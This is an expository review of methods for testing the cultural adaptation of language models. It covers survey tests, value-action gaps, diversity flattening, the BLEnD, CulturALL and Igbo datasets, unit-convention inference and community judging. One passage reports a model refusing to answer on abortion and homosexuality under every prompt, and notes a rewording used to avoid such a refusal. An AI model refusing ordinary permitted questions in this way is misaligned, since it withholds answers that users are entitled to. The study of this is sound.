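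Free answers can reveal replies that fit none of a survey's options, which multiple choice hides. When models played Germans and Americans, about 5 to 7% of their replies were of this kind, mostly on God and abortion. This never happened for Bangladesh or, in a further test, for the Philippines. Kabir and colleagues interpret the German and American replies as an accurate reflection of societies that leave such matters to the individual. However, models can also decline to answer because of safety training. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama3.1-8B refused to answer on abortion and homosexuality under all 30 prompts, none of which named a country.

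### Stated values and chosen actions

Even a stable answer about values may not predict what a model recommends. *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, by Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), introduces ValueActionLens, a test that compares a model's stated values with the actions it chooses. The test covers 56 of Schwartz's values in 12 countries and 11 areas of life, such as work and health. For each combination, the dataset contains one machine-written action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, which makes 14,784 actions in total. A model first rates how much it agrees with the value, then chooses between the two actions.

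In a scenario about health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini rejected the value "social power". It then chose an action in which the speaker decides which doctor the family will see and makes sure everyone complies.

By a simple count, stated values and actions conflicted in 14 to 19% of cases for each of the seven models Shen and colleagues tested. Some of these conflicts may not be real, because a person can dislike social power and still choose the family's doctor. Shen and colleagues report poor agreement between values and actions, with average F1 scores from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. However, their F1 score counts only how well stated values and actions match on disagreement, and the models agreed with most values.

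The test therefore finds some inconsistency, but not the near-total disconnect that an F1 of 0.18 suggests. It also includes no data on what Nigerians would choose, so a model could be consistent but wrong about Nigeria. The "actions" are choices between two written sentences, so they don't show what a model would do in a conversation. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) describes another comparison, in which three ways of measuring a model's values all correlated only weakly with its behaviour in value-laden scenarios.

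### A better fit with less variety

*Aligned but Flattened* shows that a survey score can rise while a model loses the differences between people. Zhang and colleagues gave six small models profiles of real WVS respondents from 14 countries, including age, education and social class, and had the models answer as those people. For questions with ordered options, the similarity of two answers is

similarity = 1 − (steps between the answers ÷ largest possible number of steps).

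For other questions, similarity is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answer and the real respondent's answer. Diversity is the average of 1 − similarity between the model's own answers for two profiles from different countries. Both scores are multiplied by 100.

Fine-tuning raised alignment in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but it also reduced every model's diversity, from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11. The real respondents' diversity was 37.9. In the most extreme case, a version of Gemma-2-9B trained without American and Australian data gained 2.2 points of alignment, but its diversity fell to 0.5 because it gave almost everyone the same answers.

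One question asks how much people trust those of another nationality. About 54% of respondents trusted them somewhat, 27% not very much and 15% not at all, which leaves about 4% who trusted them completely. Nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "not very much" for every profile. The next table shows how three ways of answering would score on this question.

| Model's answers | Alignment | Diversity |
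|---|---|---|
| Always "not very much" | 74 | 0 |
| Always "somewhat" | 79 | 0 |
| The human shares, assigned to profiles at random | 73 | 27 |

A model that reproduces the exact split of opinion but can't predict who holds which view gets the lowest alignment score of the three. Giving everyone the same moderate answer scores higher, so developers who select models by alignment alone will tend to choose flattened models. This adds to the problem with C-DIST, which can be high when adapters hardly differ.

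The experiment probably exaggerates how much diversity the models lost, because Zhang and colleagues recorded only each model's most probable answer. Even a model that had learned exactly what share of people chose each answer would have printed "somewhat" every time and scored zero for diversity. Reading the answer probabilities, as Cao and colleagues did, would show whether the variety was gone or just hidden. The human diversity figure of 37.9 also includes ordinary disagreement between individuals, so not all of the missing diversity is cultural.

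### Do models agree more than people do?

Pothugunta and Lalor used cultural consensus theory, which infers shared answers from patterns of agreement, to look for flattening. They asked ten models how people in ten countries would answer WVS questions on 12 topics. Using six wordings with each model produced 60 sets of answers per country. They compared these with the human data on the shared answer to each question and on how much of the variation in answers a single pattern explained. The more variation that pattern explains, the stronger the consensus.

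On questions about corruption, the models' shared answers matched people's shared answers 80% of the time in ethnically diverse countries and 88% in more homogeneous ones. But the main pattern of answers explained more of the variation among models than among people, by 23 percentage points in the diverse countries and 12 in the more homogeneous ones. The models reproduced the majority view but overstated how widely people share it.

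On happiness and well-being, the result was reversed in the five more homogeneous countries (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands). The main pattern explained about 31 percentage points less of the variation among models than among people, and the shared answers of models and people matched on only 36% of questions. However, the sample questions ask how often a family has gone without food, medicine, income or shelter, or felt unsafe from crime at home. If most Dutch people answer "never", they agree because they live in a rich country, which has little to do with a shared idea of happiness.

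The 60 combinations of model and prompt are also not a sample of any population, and they aren't independent informants, since each model appears six times and five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family. Most of the prompts ask how "someone" from the country would answer, which encourages a typical answer instead of one person's view. Strong agreement is therefore partly a result of the test's design.

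Bang and colleagues found that even models from different developers make similar mistakes. Combining the 16 models they tested was worth only 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone. If the models' errors had been unrelated, the combination would have been worth 207. When the best model missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement among models is therefore poor evidence that they are right about a culture.

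### Why keep survey tests?

Despite these faults, representative surveys remain the main standard for checking a model against a known population, because a panel of experts can't measure how many people hold a view. Khan and colleagues say their results don't make survey tests "fundamentally invalid". They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and try to disprove their own findings.

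Researchers can reduce the circularity by testing on a different survey. Suh and colleagues tested their Pew-trained models on the GSS, which uses different respondents and methods. The models' error was 39 to 42% lower than that of the best alternative, so they had learned patterns that hold beyond Pew's surveys. Training on the WVS likewise improved Cao and colleagues' models on Pew's Global Attitudes questions.

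A model cannot have memorised the results of polls conducted after it was trained. Bang and colleagues collected 250 questions from polls conducted in nine countries between 1 October and 6 November 2026. Depending on the model, the 16 models' predictions were as accurate as estimates from a sample of 7 to 49 respondents, and the models ranked almost the same as on older surveys. Memorisation can therefore inflate a score without being the reason some models predict better than others.

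Researchers can account for part of the instability by asking each question with the options in both orders and in several tones, then reporting the spread as well as the average. Libovický found that a stable average needs about 100 sampled answers, whereas most earlier studies used between one and ten. Rewording the question itself requires more care. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of the importance of God to avoid a refusal, answers became less stable. Restoring the original wording reduced the problem.

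These repairs are easiest where pollsters are already active. The new polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better. On Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro and GlobalOpinionQA, the best model was only as informative as a sample of 13 to 17 respondents. A developer who adapts a model to Somalia may have to pay for new interviews to get a clean test.

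## How can adaptation be tested in realistic use?

People ask chatbots what to cook for guests, how to word an email, or whether their mother should move in with them. Tests can get closer to this kind of use in several steps.

| Kind of test | Example item | What a good response shows |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | What is the most common snack for school children in Australia? | The model can recall a common habit when the question names the country |
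| Judgement of a scenario | Sarah eats with her left hand at a friend's dinner in India. Is that acceptable? | The model can apply a norm when the question points to it |
| Open-ended answer | How does an Igbo family interpret a kola nut that breaks into five parts? | The model can explain a custom without seeing the answer among options |
| Conversation with implicit cues | A user who has given a French phone number asks what temperature a thermometer shows | The model uses what it can infer about the user |
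| Task with a user | An Indian employee uses the model's suggestions to write an email asking her boss for a holiday | The model helps a person do something in her own way |

Good results on the tests lower in the table are more useful to a developer, but bad results are harder to interpret. If a model gives the man with the widowed mother poor advice, it may lack a fact about his community, have the fact but not use it, or write badly. The easier tests help the developer identify which of these caused the poor advice.

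### Everyday facts

BLEnD, a dataset from 2024, consists of everyday questions such as what time people in a region usually have dinner. Native speakers wrote the questions and answered them from their own experience, without search engines or language models. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended it from 16 to 33 language-culture pairs for a competition between research teams. For most of the new pairs, they translated existing questions and had at least five local people answer them.

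Teams could compete in two formats, short answer and multiple choice. Each multiple-choice question had four options, and the wrong ones reflected answers from other countries. The organisers' baseline was GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt, and the table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

| Country | Multiple choice, in English | Short answer, in English | Short answer, in a local language |
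|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 94.3 | 58.2 | 64.6 (Arabic) |
| France | 97.4 | 67.4 | 78.6 (French) |
| Ireland | 91.1 | 60.0 | 41.0 (Irish) |
| Japan | 89.0 | 54.0 | 66.4 (Japanese) |
| Morocco | 84.9 | 43.4 | 31.2 (Arabic) |

Answer options help a model because it can guess, or rule out an answer that it associates with another country. Strict marking also lowers the short-answer scores, since an answer has to match a listed one almost word for word. When one team had people check its Persian answers, the scores were 18 percentage points higher than the marking program's. Raising the scores by that much would still leave a large gap for Morocco.

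The best teams hardly improved on the GPT-4.1 baseline. The top multiple-choice system averaged 94.8% on the new datasets, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4.1. The top short-answer system, which supplied GPT-5.2 with retrieved passages about each region, tied with GPT-4.1 at 59.5%. But on the older part of BLEnD, two teams got every question about China right. That part has been public since 2024, and Ousidhoum and colleagues think it plausible that GPT-5 and Gemini were trained on it. A new model's score on those questions may mostly reflect whether they were in its training data.

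Reusing questions from one country in another also produces some that make little sense there. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) criticises BLEnD for asking what people in Northern Nigeria eat at Thanksgiving, which nobody there celebrates.

### When a translated test misleads

Translation is a cheap way to get a test in a new language, but the questions still reflect what mattered to the people who wrote the original. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, gave 29 models machine-translated versions of MMLU in five Nordic and Baltic languages, along with tests that people had written in those languages. They first measured how similarly the two kinds of test ranked the models. Leaving ties aside, their measure, Kendall's tau, is

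agreement = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

Similar rankings are weak evidence that one test can replace another, since a strong model tends to beat a weak one on almost anything. Thellmann and colleagues therefore predicted each model's score on the local test from its size and its reading comprehension in the language. They then added its translated MMLU score and calculated

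added value = share of variation explained with the translated score − share explained without it.

| Local test | Ranking agreement | Added value |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 0.128 |
| Quiz from Norway's public broadcaster | 0.85 | 0.041 |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 0.009 |
| Facts about Swedish people and events | 0.51 | 0.035 (not statistically significant) |

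Translated MMLU and the Danish citizenship tests ranked models similarly, but the translated scores added almost nothing to what model size and reading comprehension already predicted about the Danish results. For facts about Sweden, even the rankings were unreliable, with about a quarter of the model pairs in the opposite order. Those questions were also the only ones without answer options, so the format may explain part of the result. Questions about Sweden are still the better way to test whether a model has learned about the country. However, translated scores did help to predict results on the Norwegian quiz, which covers Norwegian culture, so local content alone doesn't make a translated test useless.

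### Situations and explanations

*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,610 questions in 14 languages, covering 51 countries and regions. Each question is based on an everyday situation, and the questions often do not name the culture. To answer one Chinese question, for example, a model has to recognise a festival in late August, recall its customs and know what different flowers symbolise.

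Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, answering 44.5% of the questions correctly with web search and 37.9% without it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 scored about 37% without search. These models are from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Translating the questions into English lowered Gemini's score by eight points, perhaps because the original wording contained clues to the culture.

Such scores don't mean that models fail at most everyday tasks. Lin and colleagues asked annotators to make a question harder if at least two of three older models could answer it, and they dropped every question that all 15 test configurations answered correctly. Some questions may also be less local than they look. Chinese volunteers who had studied the languages were responsible for the English, Japanese, Korean and Spanish items, and the one for Japanese had lived in a Japanese-speaking community for a year. GPT-4o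 drafted other items from posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. Japanese was one of the harder languages, possibly in part because of mistakes in the questions.

CulturALL accepts only short, objective answers, so it can't test whether a model can explain a custom. Uzor and colleagues tested this by asking the same questions in two formats. Their dataset contains 296 questions about Igbo life in Nigeria, which they drew from community sources and checked with native speakers. In the multiple-choice format, the wrong options represent typical mistakes, such as a Western custom or a generalisation about all of Africa. In the open format, the model has to explain the answer in two to four sentences.

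A native-speaking linguist marked the explanations for 59 of the questions. On those questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 97.2% and 26.0%, and none of the other six models explained more than 4.5% correctly. Most models' explanations were almost entirely wrong in both languages, and were no less accurate in Igbo than in English.

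Part of this gap comes from options that are too easy to reject. For a proverb about sharing within the extended family, one wrong option recommends dividing everything equally "to promote absolute egalitarianism", which a model can reject without knowing anything about the Igbo. The open-ended scores depend on one person's marking, and all the models tested are now old. Even so, a developer who saw only the multiple-choice results would have badly overestimated what these models could tell an Igbo user.

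### Knowing where a user comes from and acting on it

A model can have the knowledge it needs and still not apply it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) presents a test that distinguishes this failure from a lack of knowledge. The test uses units of measurement because most countries have a fixed convention and adapting to it carries little risk.

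Miao and colleagues wrote 3,672 conversations, each of which comes with a picture and ends with a question about it. In one, a customer gives the name Antoine and a French phone number, then asks what temperature a thermometer shows. The thermometer has both scales, and the model passes if it answers in Celsius, whatever number it gives. The American version changes only the name, to James, and the phone number, and the answer should be in Fahrenheit. The conversations cover ten countries and include questions about temperature, distance, speed, room size and price.

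The researchers had the user reveal nothing about their origin, give one or two indirect cues, or state "I am from France". For every conversation, they asked the model where the user came from and, separately, had it answer the user's question. They tested Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and versions of Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.2.

After one cue, the models' accuracy in naming the country rose from near zero to around 80%, and after two it was almost perfect. Their accuracy in choosing the unit started at about 30 to 60%, since a model can often guess a unit from the picture. It rose much more slowly and was still well below their accuracy in naming the country after two cues, even though the prompt told the models to adapt the answer to the user's cultural background.

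The two questions let a developer work out why a model chose the wrong unit. Naming France shows that the model can infer the country from the cues, and answering in Celsius once the user says she is French shows that it can apply the French convention. A model that can do both but still gives Antoine a temperature in Fahrenheit has failed to apply the convention of the country it can infer. Most of the models did better once the user stated her country, but Llama still often chose the wrong unit, so it may not have associated countries with units.

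When Miao and colleagues told the models to work out the user's background before answering, the best model in each family that could reason step by step chose the unit about as accurately as it named the country. Smaller models still lagged. If a model can name the country but still chooses the wrong unit, changing the prompt or training it to use context is likely to help more than teaching it more facts about France.

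The researchers also checked that the cues were clear enough for people to recognize. Participants who had lived in the country concerned for at least five of the past 15 years played the chatbot's role. They chose the right unit in 91% of the conversations with cues from that country. The researchers mixed in some American conversations so that nobody could succeed by always giving the same unit, and participants chose correctly in 75% of those. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers had excluded people who got most answers wrong.

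A model could score fairly well on this test without adapting. Most of the ten countries use metric units, so a model that always answered in metric units and dollars would be right in about 74% of the conversations. A stricter score would count a success only if the model got both Antoine's and James's versions right.

Miao and colleagues also asked about expressions with no fixed answer, such as whether a clock shows afternoon or evening. The models' answers varied more between countries as the cues accumulated, but this does not necessarily show adaptation. In a sample of Gemini's answers, one cue changed "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries, so its effect was nearly the same whichever country it suggested.

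Guessing a user's culture is riskier on other subjects. Antoine may have grown up in Texas. His name is a good enough reason to answer in Celsius, where a mistake does little harm, but not to assume anything about what he owes his mother. A good model would ask him about that.

### Asking people what is wrong with an answer

In the most realistic tests, people use the model for their own tasks, as in the Indian writing study. Researchers could have people consult one of two models about a real family decision, without telling them which model it is. A week later, the researchers could ask whether they followed the advice and what they had to correct. Because users choose what to ask, such a test can uncover problems that a prepared list of questions would miss. Other people should also judge the answers, since there is no answer key and a pleasant conversation may leave a user satisfied with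 bad advice.

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) propose that members of a community judge how AI represents it and explain their reasons. They take the word "thick" from Ryle and Geertz. They tried the method on AI-generated images with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Participants wrote prompts for scenes they knew, commented individually on the resulting images, and then discussed them in workshops of about four hours.

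The participants commented on five aspects of the images. Qadri and colleagues do not settle how the method should change for text. The last column of the table lists questions that judges could ask about advice to the man with the widowed mother.

| Aspect | Example from the images | Question about written advice |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower has the wrong form | Does it misstate a law or a custom? |
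| Missingness | Images of Sri Lanka, an island, never include a beach | Does it forget the man's brothers, whom any neighbour would mention? |
| Specificity | A sari looks northern Indian instead of Marathi | Would it suit any Asian family equally well? |
| Coherence | Women wear jewellery at a press club, where women go to protest | Does it propose a sensible conversation in front of the wrong people? |
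| Connotation | Every Pakistani man has a beard | Does it make the family sound backward? |

A single score from 1 to 5 would mix these problems together. Kommers and colleagues point out that several variables can capture context that one variable misses, so judges could score each aspect separately and add a sentence of explanation. Some judges will be unable to explain an objection, just as several of the participants could only say that an image had a certain "vibe". Developers shouldn't dismiss such objections, because a group discussion may bring out the reason.

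### Who should judge, and what if they disagree?

Qadri and colleagues' participants thought outsiders would mistake stereotypes for accurate pictures, and one admitted he would do the same if asked about Africa. Living in the right country wasn't always enough to judge accuracy. In the Pakistani workshop, a participant from Skardu described Nauroz as a ten-day spring festival with egg-breaking contests, while another had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi. A woman from Kashmir noted that showing Muslim women may count as diversity elsewhere, but they are the majority in Kashmir.

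Developers should choose judges according to the question. For example, they need mothers, sons and daughters-in-law to judge advice about whether a mother should move in with her son and his wife, because the advice would affect each of them differently.

Discussion can settle disagreements about facts, as it did when the participants compared their versions of Nauroz, but some disagreements are about what a good answer should do. One Pakistani participant argued that images should show women in traditional clothes because few dress otherwise, while another wanted at least one picture in four to show a woman from a modern society. They may have agreed about what Pakistani women wear. More discussion might have led to a compromise, but it couldn't have shown that either of them was wrong.

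Discussion can also change people's judgements, and a confident speaker may sway the rest. Qadri and colleagues had people comment alone first, which preserves their original views. Developers should avoid averaging these views afterwards, since an average can hide disagreement, as it did with the German answers on the duty of care. If mothers like advice that daughters-in-law reject, the advice probably favours the mothers. The model could instead tell the man that his mother and his wife may see the move differently, and suggest how to raise it with each of them.

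### Can a language model replace the judges?

Community judges are slow and expensive, so developers often use another model to score the answers. Uzor and colleagues compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores with their linguist's on 1,238 answers from seven other models. The two agreed closely on language quality, with a weighted kappa of 0.83 (a measure of agreement that treats near misses as less serious than large differences). On cultural accuracy, weighted kappa was below 0.12, and Gemini's scores were far too high. This is unsurprising, since Gemini itself had explained only about a quarter of the same customs correctly.

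With only one human marker, some of the disagreement may reflect that person's own judgement. Model judges can also do better in other settings, as in the ArabPref study, where GPT-4o's ratings agreed fairly well with those of native speakers. A model is more reliable when it compares an answer with one that local people have written, as in CulturALL, because the comparison doesn't depend on what the model has learned about the custom. It can also check grammar and pick out unusable answers. For anything else, a developer should have people from each subgroup re-mark a sample, and use the model's marks only for the kinds of answer where they agree with those people's marks.

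### A protocol for one adapted model

Suppose a developer has trained an adapter to advise families in Tamil Nadu, the Indian state whose capital is Chennai. A fair test could have five parts:

1. Test the original model without the adapter, first with a plain prompt and then with one that names Tamil Nadu and asks the model to consider the user's background before answering. If the second prompt works as well as the adapter, the training was unnecessary.
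2. Train a wrong-culture control, which is a second adapter on the same base model with equally many examples in the same form, but about Poland.
3. Have people from Tamil Nadu who haven't seen the training data write at least 200 new situations, and keep them unpublished. Some should concern topics that the training left out entirely, such as funerals, and some should be exceptions to a norm. Others should be conversations with indirect cues, each with a Polish version to check that the adapter doesn't give Polish users Tamil advice.
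4. Recruit judges from several subgroups, for instance by age, sex, caste, religion, and city or village. Each judge reads the answers in random order without knowing which model wrote them, decides whether each is acceptable and says why. The group discussion comes afterwards.
5. Check general ability in Tamil and English with tests of mathematics, factual knowledge and following instructions. Translated tests are good enough for school subjects. The developer should count unusable answers separately from wrong ones, because an adapter may only have changed how the model replies.

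The most important comparison is between the two adapters. Suppose the judges accept 50% of the original model's answers, 58% of the Polish adapter's and 64% of the Tamil adapter's. The Tamil adapter has gained 14 points, but the Polish adapter, which is the control, gained 8 without any Tamil material, so only 6 points are due to the training data's content about Tamil Nadu. With 200 situations, the margin of error on that difference could be almost 10 points, and with 1,000 it would be about 4. Testing both adapters on the same situations usually reduces the margin.

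The developer should also calculate the difference for each subgroup. If acceptance rises by 15 points among sons and falls by 10 among daughters-in-law, the overall average may still rise even though the chatbot has become worse for the women who will share a house with the mother.
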